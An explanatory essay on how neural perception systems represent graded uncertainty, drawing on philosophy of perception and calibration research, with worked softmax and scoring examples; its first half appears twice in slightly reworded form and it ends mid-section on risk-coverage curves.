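# How learned perception systems represent graded uncertainty about their inputs

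## What separates an uncertain answer from a coarse or an unspecified one

Neural network perception systems take in an image and output a label or a sentence. Many images do not settle which label is right, because they are blurred, dark, cropped or open to two readings. A system represents graded uncertainty about such an image if it supports several possibilities at once, in degrees that change with the evidence. Someone who sees only the output can easily confuse this uncertainty with a coarse answer, which names only a broad category, or an unspecified one, which leaves out a detail regardless of what the system has registered about it.

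Take a blurred photograph of a golden-winged warbler, a small grey North American songbird with a yellow crown, a yellow wing patch and a black throat. Someone shows it to a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text) and asks what is in the picture. The model answers "bird". The answer is correct, and at least four situations could lie behind it:

1. The model's support is spread over several species, and "bird" is a word that covers them all.
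2. The model represents the animal as a bird and as nothing finer. Species play no part in what it has computed about this picture.
3. The model has identified a golden-winged warbler and does not mention it.
4. The question never asked for the species, so "bird" answers it in full.

A model has graded uncertainty about a bird's species only if its support is spread over several species. The answer "bird" is coarse and leaves the species unspecified whether or not the model is uncertain, so the answer alone isn't enough to tell. When a question doesn't require the species, a model may answer "bird" while its support is split between species or while nearly all of it rests on one.

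The differences matter to anyone who relies on the answer. If the model has identified the species but not mentioned it, a follow-up question will bring it out. If its support is spread over several species, the same question gets a guess, which may be a good one, and a sharper photograph should improve it. If the model represents only "bird", it will still name a species, since language models usually give a name when asked, but the choice will depend little on the photograph. Tests that distinguish the four cases use contrasts like these.

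### From image to answer

A vision-language model usually has two main parts, a vision encoder and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches (a 224-by-224-pixel image yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels) and turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers. Successive layers mix information between patches, so the embedding for a patch of yellow comes to reflect the grey wing around it. A connecting layer converts the embeddings into a format the language model can process along with the question. The language model computes a score for every possible next token (piece of text), picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. Detail can be lost at any of these stages; for example, the encoder may separate two warblers that the language model then fails to distinguish.

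A plain image classifier is simpler, and it shows what a probability over labels is. The network gives each label a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: raise *e* to the power of each score, then divide by the sum of the results. With invented scores for the blurred warbler and only four labels to choose from:

| Label | Score | *e* to the score | Probability |
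|---|---|---|---|
| Golden-winged warbler | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.46 |
| Chestnut-sided warbler | 1.4 | 4.06 | 0.25 |
| Black-capped chickadee | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.21 |
| House sparrow | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.08 |

The probability that the animal is a warbler is 0.46 + 0.25 = 0.71, and the probability that it is a bird is 1. A classifier can therefore be uncertain about the species but certain about the category, and answering "bird" is then a sensible way to avoid error. If a sharper photograph raises the top score to 6.0 and leaves the others unchanged, the probability of golden-winged warbler rises to 0.98. But softmax produces numbers that sum to one for any input, even a photograph of a teapot, so the form of the output does not show that the numbers measure anything about the world.

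The probabilities in a language model's output need more care, because they are probabilities of writing particular tokens, not of the animal being a particular species. Rahnev et al. (2021), in a debate over whether perception is probabilistic, set out the three conditions that any probability must meet: it is never negative, the whole space of outcomes has probability one, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up. The animal must therefore be at least as likely to be a bird as to be a golden-winged warbler, since every golden-winged warbler is a bird. Yet a language model answering a birdwatcher's question may give 0.6 to the first token of "golden-winged" and 0.1 to "bird". This is consistent with the conditions, because the model can't write both "bird" and "golden" in the same place, even though the animal can be both a bird and a golden-winged warbler. A token's probability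 reflects both the support for a species and how people tend to name things.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Some of the uncertainty comes from the image. If blur has erased the wing patch, even an expert could not recover it from the same file. Some comes from the model's limited learning. If its training data included few golden-winged warblers, a model may be uncertain about even a sharp photograph. Some comes from the wording of the question, since "What is this?" may be a request for the kind of animal, the species, the sex, or whether the picture is a photograph or a painting. All three can lower the same confidence score, but the first calls for a better picture, the second for more training, and the third for a clearer question.

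Siegel (2020), in *How can perceptual experiences explain uncertainty?*, distinguishes two things in human and animal perception: noise, where the same stimulus causes different brain responses on different occasions, and ambiguity, where different states of the environment can cause the same signal. A trained network has little of this noise, because it computes practically the same scores each time it gets the same image file. When its answers vary between runs, the cause is usually the random sampling of tokens. Ambiguity, however, applies fully to networks, since a blurred warbler and a blurred chickadee can produce almost the same pixels.

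Machine-learning researchers usually sort uncertainty into two kinds, though the distinction is disputed. *Aleatoric* uncertainty, such as that caused by blur, is the part that more training data would not remove. *Epistemic* uncertainty, such as that caused by scarce training examples, is the part that more data would remove.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what one holds fixed. Given only this photograph, the lost wing patch cannot be recovered, but a second photograph or a recording of the song would shrink the "irreducible" part. Definitions also differ. Some researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how much several models trained on the same task disagree. If none of those models ever saw a golden-winged warbler and all of them confidently answer "chestnut-sided", this measure is zero even though more data would plainly help. Uncertainty about what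 the question means fits neither category, because resolving it takes a follow-up question to the asker rather than a better image or more bird pictures. When diagnosing one model's vague answer, it is safer to name the source (image, learning or wording) than to force it into one of the two categories.

### Confidence within perception or after it

Philosophers who disagree about vague perception draw sharper distinctions between the ways a hedged report can come about than engineering vocabulary offers. Their dispute is about conscious human experience, and Morrison (2016) says in *Perceptual Confidence* that his view leaves open which brain computations underlie that experience. No position in the dispute therefore implies that a vision encoder has or lacks confidence.

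Morrison's main example is a figure who walks towards you from far off. At first it looks as though it could be your friend Isaac, then as though it probably is, and from a few metres away as though it simply is. Everyone agrees that your beliefs pass through these degrees of confidence. Morrison claims that the experience itself does too, assigning confidence both to the possibility that it's Isaac and to the possibility that it isn't. On the rival view, *post-perceptual confidence*, experience only presents things as being some way, and the degrees enter with belief. Unconscious processing earlier in the brain could still weigh probabilities on this view, but the weights wouldn't carry over into experience.

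His argument depends on what happens when you trust your experience completely. If you trust a source completely, you adopt its degree of confidence. For example, if your doctor is 40 percent confident that your leg is fractured, you will be too. If you trust your experience of the approaching figure in the same way, at some point you will be slightly more confident than not that it is Isaac, say 55 percent. This is easy to explain if the experience itself assigned 55 percent. But if it simply presented the figure as Isaac, your confidence should have been 100 percent, and if it presented somebody else, zero.

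A defender of the rival view could reply that the experience is indeterminate. Perhaps it presents "Isaac or Aaron", but Morrison answers that this gives you no reason to lean towards Isaac. Perhaps it presents a type of person of whom Isaac is a borderline case, but then trusting the experience completely should not make you more than 50 percent confident that the person is Isaac. Or perhaps the brain is in a state halfway between representing Isaac and not representing him, like a switch stuck between on and off. Morrison says that if the switch's position corresponds to a level of confidence, anyone who gives this reply has accepted his view. In the warbler example, a representation of "bird" or of "warbler or chickadee" does not by itself favour one species over another, as a spread of confidence across species does.

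Morrison's own later paper, *Third-personal evidence for perceptual confidence* (2023), reveals a weakness in this argument. It describes how a defender of the rival view could say that experience presents a range without weights. A passenger with closed eyes feels the car turn by somewhere between 80 and 100 degrees. If the passenger then favours 90, the reason may be a background belief about how most street corners are built. The same can happen in a vision-language model. Its encoder may deliver only "small grey bird with a dark throat", and the language model may favour "chickadee" because chickadees are common in its training text. The output is then uneven across species, although the image contributed no weights. Uneven output is therefore poor evidence of a graded reading of the image unless the unevenness changes as the image changes.

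Confidence in Morrison's sense requires at least an approximate ratio between the possibilities, so a bare "possibly" or "maybe" does not qualify. Morrison also distinguishes giving a possibility zero confidence from not representing it. If you are waiting for Isaac and someone else opens the door, your experience may represent Isaac and give him zero confidence, but it does not represent your long-forgotten friend Deborah at all. Similarly, a model that has ruled out the golden-winged warbler and a model that does not represent it can both output "bird", but only the first has used the evidence against that species.

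Siegel takes a position between the two camps. On this view, some experiences may be states of uncertainty that present several incompatible possibilities at once as ways the world might be, but experience never assigns probabilities to them. A network could be uncertain in the same ungraded way if it had several species active with no meaningful order among them.

Behavioural experiments have not settled whether human experience itself represents uncertainty. Morrison (2016) discusses experiments in which people use sight and touch together to judge which of two cylinders is taller, while the experimenter secretly makes the two senses conflict. People follow sight when the image is clear and touch when it is degraded. They somehow weigh the reliability of each sense, but this could happen before, in or after experience, and their reports would be the same. By 2023, after a review of recordings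 from monkey brains, Morrison considered the scientific evidence supportive but not decisive. Artificial networks are easier to study in one respect, because a researcher can read and alter every number between the image and the answer.

### Precision instead of confidence

Denison (2017), in *Precision, Not Confidence, Describes the Uncertainty of Perceptual Experience*, objects that confidence cannot belong to an experience, because it depends on a question. Someone looking at a tablecloth by candlelight may be very confident that it is red rather than blue but not very confident that it is scarlet rather than crimson, even though the experience is the same. On her account, the experience is complete before any question is specified, whereas confidence takes four steps: represent the perceptual information, specify a question, specify the possible answers, and assign them probabilities.

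She proposes that experience does have *precision*, meaning how well it separates nearby values along some dimension such as colour or letter shape. One can picture the representation as a smooth curve over that dimension, narrow when it is precise and broad when it is imprecise. Confidence comes from drawing category boundaries across the curve and measuring how much of it falls between them. Similarly, the invented classifier above uses one set of scores to give 1 for "Is it a bird?", 0.71 for "Is it a warbler?" and 0.46 for "Is it a golden-winged warbler?". A reported confidence is therefore incomplete without the question and the permitted answers.

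Denison's account also distinguishes two kinds of ambiguity. An out-of-focus letter that might be an E or an F produces a distribution with one broad peak between the two letters. The Necker cube, a line drawing that can be seen as a cube from either of two viewpoints, produces two narrow peaks, and people see one interpretation at a time without feeling any doubt. A classifier that gives each label a probability of 0.5 would represent both cases identically.

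In *Perceptual Confidence and Categorization*, Morrison (2017) replies that most of the disagreement is about words. Denison reserves "confidence" for the probability that a decision is correct, while Morrison uses it for any subjective probability, including one spread smoothly over a continuous range. A conscious "precision" curve would then be a special case of his view. I think he is right that much of the disagreement is verbal, but the two quantities can still differ.

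## What separates an uncertain answer from a coarse or an unspecified one

Neural network perception systems take an image and produce a label or a sentence. Many images are too blurred, dark, cropped or ambiguous to determine which label is right. A system represents graded uncertainty about such an image if it gives support to several possibilities at once, in degrees that change with the evidence. From the output alone, this is easy to confuse with a coarse answer, which names only a broad category, or an unspecified one, which omits a detail regardless of what the system has registered about it.

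Take a blurred photograph of a golden-winged warbler, a small grey North American songbird with a yellow crown, a yellow wing patch and a black throat. Someone shows it to a vision-language model (a model that takes images and text and answers in text) and asks what is in the picture. The model answers "bird". The answer is correct, and at least four situations could lie behind it:

1. The model spreads its support over several species, and "bird" is a word that covers them all.
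2. The model represents the animal as a bird and as nothing finer. Species play no part in what it has computed about this picture.
3. The model has identified a golden-winged warbler and does not mention it.
4. The question never asked for the species, so "bird" answers it in full.

A model has graded uncertainty about a bird's species only when its support is spread over several species. The answer "bird" doesn't reveal whether this is so, because it is coarse and leaves the species unspecified either way. If the question doesn't require a species, a model may answer "bird" when its support is split between species or when nearly all of it rests on one.

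The differences matter to anyone who relies on the answer. If the model represents the species but didn't mention it, a follow-up question should bring it out. If its support is spread over several species, the same question gets a guess, perhaps a good one, and a sharper photograph should improve it. If the model represents only "bird", it may still name a species when asked, but that name will depend little on the picture. Tests that distinguish the four cases use contrasts like these.

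### From image to answer

A vision-language model usually has two main parts, a vision encoder and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small square patches (a 224-by-224-pixel image yields 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels) and turns each patch into an embedding, a list of numbers. Successive layers then mix information between patches, so that the embedding for a yellow patch comes to reflect the grey wing around it. A connecting layer converts the results into the language model's format, and the language model processes them together with the question. It scores every token, or piece of text, that could come next, picks one, appends it and repeats until the answer is complete. Detail can be lost at any of these stages. For example, the encoder may produce different embeddings for two warblers that the language model then fails to distinguish.

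A plain image classifier is simpler, and it shows what a probability over labels is. The network gives each label a score, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: raise *e* to the power of each score, then divide by the sum of the results. With invented scores for the blurred warbler and only four labels to choose from:

| Label | Score | *e* to the score | Probability |
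|---|---|---|---|
| Golden-winged warbler | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.46 |
| Chestnut-sided warbler | 1.4 | 4.06 | 0.25 |
| Black-capped chickadee | 1.2 | 3.32 | 0.21 |
| House sparrow | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.08 |

The probability that the animal is a warbler is 0.46 + 0.25 = 0.71, and the probability that it is a bird is 1. So a classifier can divide its probability among several species while assigning all of it to birds, and answering "bird" is then a sensible way to avoid error. If a sharper photograph raises the top score to 6.0 and leaves the others unchanged, the probability of golden-winged warbler rises to 0.98. But softmax produces numbers that sum to one for any input, even a photograph of a teapot, so the form of the output does not establish that the numbers measure anything about the world.

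The probabilities in a language model's output need more careful interpretation because they are probabilities of writing particular tokens. Rahnev et al. (2021), in a debate over whether perception is probabilistic, set out three conditions that any probability must meet: it is never negative, the whole space of outcomes has probability one, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up. Under these conditions, an animal must be at least as likely to be a bird as to be a golden-winged warbler, since every golden-winged warbler is a bird. Yet a language model answering a birdwatcher's question about the animal may give 0.6 to "golden" as its first token and 0.1 to "bird". These values don't violate the conditions, because only one of the two words can be the first token, even though the animal can be both a bird and a golden-winged warbler. A token probability therefore reflects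 both support for a species and people's habits in naming things.

### Where the uncertainty comes from

Some uncertainty comes from the image. If blur has wiped out a bird's wing patch, an expert with the same file could not recover it either. Some comes from the model's limited training. A model trained on few golden-winged warblers may be uncertain about one even in a sharp photograph. Some comes from the wording of the question. "What is this?" may be a request for the kind of animal, the species, the sex of the bird, or whether the picture is a photograph or a painting. All three kinds of uncertainty can lower the same confidence score, but the first calls for a better picture, the second for more training, and the third for a clearer question.

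Siegel (2020), in *How can perceptual experiences explain uncertainty?*, distinguishes noise from ambiguity in human and animal perception. Noise means that the same stimulus causes different brain responses on different occasions, while ambiguity means that different states of the environment can cause the same signal. A trained network has very little such noise, since it normally computes practically the same scores each time it gets the same image file. When its answers vary from one run to the next, the reason is usually that its tokens are picked at random. Ambiguity applies fully to networks, because a blurred warbler and a blurred chickadee can produce almost the same pixels.

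Machine-learning researchers usually sort uncertainty into two kinds. *Aleatoric* uncertainty, such as that caused by blur, would remain however much training data was added. *Epistemic* uncertainty, such as that caused by a shortage of training examples, is the part that more data would remove. Researchers dispute this distinction, and the warbler example shows why.

The line between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on what information is treated as fixed. If this photograph is all there is, the missing wing patch can't be recovered, but a second photograph or a recording of the song would reduce the supposedly "irreducible" uncertainty. Definitions also differ. Some researchers measure epistemic uncertainty by how much several models trained on the same task disagree. If none of those models has ever seen a golden-winged warbler and all of them answer "chestnut-sided" with high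 probability, this measure finds no epistemic uncertainty, even though more data would help. Uncertainty about the wording of the question doesn't fit either category well, because it is resolved by asking what the person meant, not by getting a better image or more bird pictures. When diagnosing one model's vague answer, it is safer to name the source (image, learning or wording) than to force it into one of the two categories.

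### Confidence within perception or after it

Philosophers who debate vague perception have drawn sharper distinctions than the engineering vocabulary offers. Their debate is about conscious human experience, and *Perceptual Confidence* (Morrison, 2016) explicitly leaves open which brain computations underlie that experience, so its view does not imply that a vision encoder has or lacks confidence. The part of the debate that is useful for models is its catalogue of the ways a hedged report can arise.

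Morrison's main example is a figure walking towards you from far off. At first it looks as though it could be your friend Isaac, then as though it probably is, and at a few metres it simply looks to be Isaac. Morrison and his opponents agree that your beliefs pass through these degrees of confidence. Morrison claims that the experience itself does too, assigning confidence to both possibilities, that it's Isaac and that it isn't. On the rival view, *post-perceptual confidence*, experience only presents things as being some way, and degrees of confidence enter with belief. Its defenders can allow that unconscious processing earlier in the brain weighs probabilities, but they deny that experience includes those probabilities.

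The argument assumes that you trust your experience completely, which means adopting its degree of confidence as your own. If you trust your doctor in this way and she is 40 percent confident that you have a fracture, you will be too. As the figure approaches, at some point you will be slightly more confident than not that it is Isaac, say 55 percent. This is easy to explain if your experience already assigned 55 percent to its being Isaac. If your experience simply presented the figure as Isaac, your confidence should have gone to 100 percent, and if it presented somebody else, to zero.

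A defender of the rival view could reply that the experience is indeterminate. It might present "Isaac or Aaron", but Morrison answers that this gives you no reason to lean towards Isaac. It might present a type of person of whom Isaac is a borderline case, but then even complete trust in the experience should not make you more than 50 percent confident that the person is Isaac. Or the brain might be in a state halfway between representing Isaac and not representing him, like a switch stuck between on and off. If the position of the switch corresponds to a level of confidence, Morrison says, then anyone who gives this reply has accepted his view. Similarly, in the warbler example, a representation of "bird", or of "warbler or chickadee", does not by itself favour one species over another, but a spread of confidence across species can.

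When a model's output favours some answers over others, that is poor evidence of a graded reading of the image unless the preference changes with the image. Morrison (2023), in *Third-personal evidence for perceptual confidence*, describes an opponent who holds that experience can present a range of possibilities without giving them weights. A passenger with closed eyes feels the car turn by somewhere between 80 and 100 degrees. If the passenger then favours 90, the reason may be a background belief about the angles of most intersections. The same could happen in a vision-language model. Its encoder may deliver only "small grey bird with a dark throat", and the language model may rank "chickadee" highest because chickadees are common in the text it was trained on. The output would then favour one species even though the image contributed no weights.

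Two of Morrison's conditions are useful here. First, confidence needs at least an approximate ratio between the possibilities, so "possibly" or "maybe" alone does not qualify. Second, giving a possibility zero confidence differs from not representing it. In the 2016 paper, Morrison imagines waiting for Isaac when someone else opens the door. Your experience may represent Isaac with zero confidence and not represent your long-forgotten friend Deborah at all. Similarly, a model can answer "bird" whether it has ruled out the golden-winged warbler or never represented it as a possibility.

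Siegel takes a position between the two camps, arguing that some experiences may well be states of uncertainty, in that they present several incompatible possibilities at once, but that no experience attaches probabilistic weights to them. A network could likewise represent uncertainty without degrees if several species were active with no meaningful ratio among them.

Behavioural experiments have not settled the question for humans. Morrison discusses experiments in which people use sight and touch together to judge which of two cylinders is taller, while the experimenter secretly makes the senses conflict. People tend to follow sight when the image is clear and touch when it is degraded. Some process in them weighs reliability, but their reports would be the same whether this happened before experience, in it or after it. By 2023, after reviewing experiments that recorded from monkeys'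 brains, Morrison considered the scientific evidence supportive but not decisive. Networks are easier to study in one respect, because a researcher with access to the weights can read and alter every number between image and answer.

### Precision instead of confidence

Denison (2017), in *Precision, Not Confidence, Describes the Uncertainty of Perceptual Experience*, objects that confidence cannot belong to experience in general because confidence, unlike experience, depends on a question. Someone looking at a tablecloth by candlelight can be very confident when judging whether it is red or blue but much less confident when judging whether it is scarlet or crimson, even though the experience is the same. On her account, confidence takes four steps: representing the perceptual information, specifying a question, specifying the possible answers, and assigning them probabilities.

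She proposes that experience instead has *precision*, meaning how well it separates nearby values along some dimension such as colour or letter shape. One can picture the representation as a smooth curve over that dimension, which is narrower when perception is more precise. Confidence comes from drawing category boundaries across the curve, so it depends on the question being asked. The same is true of the invented classifier above, where one set of scores yields 1 for "Is it a bird?", 0.71 for "Is it a warbler?" and 0.46 for "Is it a golden-winged warbler?". A report of "the model's confidence" is therefore incomplete without the question and the permitted answers.

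Her account also distinguishes two cases for which a classifier could output the same label probabilities, 0.5 and 0.5. An out-of-focus letter that might be an E or an F gives one broad hump between the two. The Necker cube, a line drawing that people can see from either of two viewpoints, gives two narrow peaks, and people see one interpretation at a time with no feeling of doubt.

Morrison (2017), in *Perceptual Confidence and Categorization*, replies that most of the disagreement is about words. Denison uses "confidence" only for the probability that a decision is correct, while he uses it for any subjective probability, including one that extends smoothly over a continuous range. A conscious precision curve would then be a special case of his own view. This resolves much of the disagreement, but the two quantities can differ. Someone's visual system may assign a probability of 0.55 to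 the person they see being Isaac and settle on that answer. If they have no access to that number but believe such recognitions are right 70 percent of the time, they will report 0.7. A model's stated confidence when it identifies a bird could likewise be based on its general record with birds rather than on that particular bird.

Morrison thinks that perception sorts things into categories automatically, before any question is asked, because a tiger has to be recognized quickly. He notes that in Denison's own account of the Necker cube, the visual system chooses between two options unprompted. But he admits he can't explain why that choice is all-or-nothing while others are graded. The two also disagree about blur. Denison holds that a sharp dot seen without glasses and a real smudge seen with them give the same experience, so there is no reason to read the first as a set of guesses about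 where the dot is. Morrison thinks the experiences ordinarily differ, because cues such as a sharp background indicate whether the blur comes from the page or from how it is being viewed. A similar distinction applies to the warbler photograph. The answer "a blurry photo of a bird" describes the picture, perhaps with full confidence, but leaves open how confident the model is about the bird.

### Imprecise content without doubt

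Block's *The Puzzle of Perceptual Precision* (2015) uses "precision" differently, to mean how narrow a range a percept attributes to a thing. Seeing a person as between 5'8" and 5'10" tall is more precise than seeing the same person as between 5'6" and 6'. Neither range needs fuzzy edges or weights on the values inside it. Such a range is the clearest model of a coarse representation. Similarly, "bird" covers many animals, and a system can apply the label without weighing them against each other.

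Block takes ranges seriously because of experiments on attention. A gap of 0.20 degrees of visual angle looks the same size when people attend to it as a gap of 0.23 degrees does when they attend elsewhere. Block finds no principled reason to call one percept accurate and the other an illusion. If both are accurate, each must attribute a range that includes both sizes. Such content could simply be abstract, as red is abstract compared with scarlet. In earlier work, Block had objected that there is no single way for a patch to look 22 percent in contrast, give or take 6, just as there is no single way to look "rectangular or triangular or circular". Jeremy Goodman took this to mean that our ability to tell things apart limits how unspecific their appearances can be. Block disowns that claim, because two guitar strings that sound the same separately can still be told apart by the beats between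 them. He doubts, though, that any such special mechanism explains the attention results.

The objection about looks doesn't apply to a network, because an embedding can stand for "bird" without looking like anything. The guitar string example still applies, because a model can correctly report that two photographs show different birds without representing the species of either.

*If perception is probabilistic, why doesn't it seem probabilistic?* (Block, 2018) notes that neurons that prefer vertical stripes also respond to stripes tilted by as much as 30 degrees, yet vertical stripes in plain view don't look tilted at all. If experience assigned some confidence to every tilt in that range, we should faintly see the tilts, and if it were merely imprecise, the stripes should look blurred. Block argues that coarse content doesn't solve the puzzle either, because a range wide enough to include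 the tilts only restates it. *Perception is rich and probabilistic* (2022) suggests a simpler answer, that perception may seem free of probabilities only because vision is rarely imprecise. Block prefers the explanation that rival neural representations suppress one another or merge, and only the outcome becomes conscious. He also warns that sensitivity to uncertainty need not involve representing it, since pea plants adjust their roots to fluctuating nutrients without a nervous system.

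One experiment bears on how far to trust reported confidence. Researchers recorded brain activity through electrodes inside the skulls of epilepsy patients who judged whether noisy pictures showed a face or a house. The patients' choices depended on the strength of both the face and house representations, but their confidence depended only on the strength of the one they chose. An alternative that was almost as strong could therefore influence the choice without changing how sure they said they were.

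## Choosing test images and scoring a confidence signal

A model's confidence, like that of the people judging faces and houses, may not reflect a strong rival interpretation, so testers need images whose possible interpretations are at least partly known in advance. They also need a way to score the confidence signal, which is any number taken from a model and read as how sure the model is. The choice of score matters because the same signal can be perfect on one score and no better than chance on another.

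### What each kind of image can prove

| Test material | What the tester knows | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Graded blur, noise or darkness | Which copy of a photograph carries less information | The correct probability of any label |
| Ambiguous figures | Two readings that both fit | How support should divide between them |
| Images labelled by many people | The share of people who chose each label | Whether those people were right, and how sure each one was |
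| Synthetic tasks | The exact probability of each label | Whether a result carries over to photographs |

The easiest test images to make are increasingly degraded copies of a photograph, such as five copies of the warbler photograph, each blurrier than the last. Blur only removes information, so a good confidence signal, averaged over many photographs, should fall as blur increases. The copies don't establish what the confidence should be at each level, such as whether 0.7 is right for the third. The expected order also holds only within one photograph, since a badly blurred truck may be easier to name than a slightly blurred warbler. If the starting images are too easy, blurring them produces few errors for a confidence score to detect. Erol (2026), in *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models*, applied one level of blur to 100 images that two models had both answered correctly, and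 each model then made only three errors.

An ambiguous figure such as the duck-rabbit has two valid readings, so a model should give both some support. The right split isn't necessarily 50–50, because it is reasonable for a model trained on more ducks than rabbits to favour the duck.

A designer also cannot assume that an image built to be ambiguous will look ambiguous. One dataset of ambiguous digits blends two digits inside an image-generating network and takes its labels from an existing digit classifier. In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) had people relabel a sample of these images. The most common human label differed from the dataset's top label for about 33 percent of them, compared with about 3 percent for ordinary handwritten digits.

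Synthetic tasks are the only material with exact answers, and *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) treats known class probabilities as essential for synthetic calibration data. The designer chooses how each class produces its measurements, draws examples, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate the posterior (the probability of each class given the measurement). Suppose two equally common species differ only in the brightness *x* of a wing patch, which is normally distributed with standard deviation 1 around +1 for one species and −1 for the other. The posterior for the brighter species is 1/(1 + *e*^(−2*x*)), which is 0.73 at *x* = 0.5. A model that outputs 0.95 there is overconfident about that one example, which the other materials could not show.

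The designer can also set the difficulty. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification via Collisions* (2024) spaces the class averages evenly along a line and shortens the line to make the classes overlap more. Such tasks, including those in which a network combines two noisy cues, are limited by their simplicity. A network can learn one curve relating brightness to species without learning which parts of a photograph count as evidence.

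### Distributions of human labels

For photographs, the nearest thing to a known probability is the share of people who choose each label. In *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019) collected these shares for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, a set of colour pictures in ten categories such as cat, deer and truck. They recruited 2,571 people online, who each chose one of the ten labels for each of 200 images. The dataset, CIFAR-10H, has 511,400 judgments, about 51 per image. Peterson and colleagues considered the pictures' small size, 32 by 32 pixels, an advantage because people seldom disagree about sharp photographs of distinct objects.

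CIFAR-10H uses the vote shares to estimate each label's probability given the image. This is reasonable, but it can fail. If most people mistake a blurred deer for a horse, the votes record a shared error. A 60–40 split between cat and dog could mean that everyone was unsure, or that 60 percent were certain they saw a cat and 40 percent were certain they saw a dog. There was also no button for "animal", so a person who could make out only four legs had to pick a species. The votes therefore can't distinguish people who saw only that it was an animal from people who were undecided between several species.

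Researchers still use the dataset. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (2026) tests models on it that learned only from ordinary single labels, which means that any resemblance to the human votes does not come from training on them. Singh and Pakrashi (2026), in *Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?*, tested eight classifiers in the same way. They also used FER+, a set of small grey photographs of faces that up to ten people each sorted into eight emotions. They measured human disagreement by normalised entropy:

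H = −(1 / log K) · Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of votes for label i and K is the number of labels. H is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the votes divide evenly among all the labels. Singh and Pakrashi computed the same quantity from each model's probabilities and compared how people and models ranked the images by it. The rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones, ranged from 0.24 to 0.35 for individual models on CIFAR-10H and from about 0.42 to 0.55 on FER+.

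Singh and Pakrashi also emphasize that on 50.4 percent of CIFAR-10H images, all eight models agreed while at least one person dissented. This figure deserves less weight than the correlations, because 51 people have more chances to disagree than eight models do. If every voter, human or model, independently picked an odd label 2 percent of the time, 51 voters would be unanimous on 36 percent of the images (0.98⁵¹) and eight voters on 85 percent (0.98⁸). The observed figures were 35.7 and 83.5 percent, so stray clicks could explain much of the gap between people and models. FER+ allows a fairer comparison because at most ten people judged each face. People were unanimous on 28.0 percent of those images and models on 56.3 percent.

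Newer datasets try to record each person's doubt. Pavlovic and colleagues asked 480 people to answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for each of the ten digits, because people told to tick every label that applies tend to stop at the first plausible one. In one version of their labels, "yes" counts as 1 and "unsure" as 0.5, and each person's scores are scaled to sum to 1. Someone who answers "yes" to 4 and "unsure" to 9 contributes two thirds to 4 and one third to 9. The image's distribution is the average over about six people. On average, 42 percent of annotators were unsure about at least one label for an ambiguous digit, compared with 14 percent for an ordinary digit.

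*Human Uncertainty-Aware Data Selection and Automatic Labeling in Visual Question Answering* (2025) uses ten human answers to each question about a photograph. The person who gave each answer also said whether they were confident in it ("yes", "maybe" or "no"), and the method converts this rating to 0.99, 0.5 or 0.01. These values are a convention, and different ones would give a different human distribution.

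Several labels on one image do not necessarily indicate uncertainty. *The Demon is in Ambiguity* (2025) describes new labels for 25,200 photographs of activities, with an average of 4.74 verbs per photograph. A person in a kitchen may be both cooking and stirring, so a model can correctly assign high confidence to both verbs. Such a dataset is useful for checking whether an answer is acceptable, but its labels do not give the probabilities of competing answers.

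### Why a wrong answer does not show ambiguity

A model can get a clear image wrong, so its errors are not a reliable substitute for human labels in identifying ambiguous images. Singh and Pakrashi found 186 faces in FER+ on which every person agreed but the models disagreed. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (2024) used a model's estimates to sort CIFAR-10H images by the source of their uncertainty. Unusual pictures that the model had learned poorly were at one end, and mostly low-quality pictures on which people disagreed were at the other.

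The labels can also be wrong. Someone told to write a 7 may produce what most readers take for a 1, and a model that answers "1" is then marked wrong even though most readers would agree with it.

Whether an answer is right or wrong proves little about how clear the image is. In the synthetic wing-patch task, an ideal observer who measures a brightness of 0.5 always names the brighter species and is right 73 percent of the time, so the right and wrong answers come from equally ambiguous measurements. To call an image ambiguous, a tester needs evidence about the image itself, such as human votes or knowledge of how it was generated.

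### Two signals with the same accuracy

Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 90 right. Signal A gives every answer a confidence of 0.9. Signal B gives 0.8 to every right answer and 0.6 to every wrong one. In the formulas below, N is the number of answers, cᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it is wrong.

*Expected calibration error* measures whether confidence matches the share of right answers. The tester sorts the answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and weights each gap by the number of answers in the bin:

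ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) · |accₘ − confₘ|

All of signal A's answers fall in one bin, where confidence and accuracy are both 0.9, so its error is 0. Signal B's answers fall in two bins. One holds 90 answers with confidence 0.8 and accuracy 1, and the other holds 10 with confidence 0.6 and accuracy 0. Its error is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.24.

The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, and lower is better:

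Brier = (1 / N) · Σᵢ (cᵢ − yᵢ)²

Signal A scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. Signal B scores 0.9 × 0.2² + 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.072, which is slightly better despite its poor calibration. Some papers sum the squared errors over all possible labels instead, so their values aren't comparable with these.

*AUROC* for error detection depends only on order. The tester pairs every right answer with every wrong one and counts the pairs in which the right answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting as half:

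AUROC = (pairs won + ½ · pairs tied) / (right answers × wrong answers)

Here there are 90 × 10 = 900 pairs. Signal A ties on all of them and gets 0.5, which is chance level, while signal B wins all of them and gets 1. How ties are counted needs checking in any paper that uses this score. *Confidence Calibration for Multimodal LLMs* (Du, Wang and colleagues, 2026) prints a formula that gives no credit for a tie, which would put signal A at 0.

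A *risk-coverage curve* shows what happens when a user accepts only the most confident answers. *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines both quantities formally. For a finite test they are:

coverage = accepted answers / N

selective risk = wrong accepted answers / accepted answers

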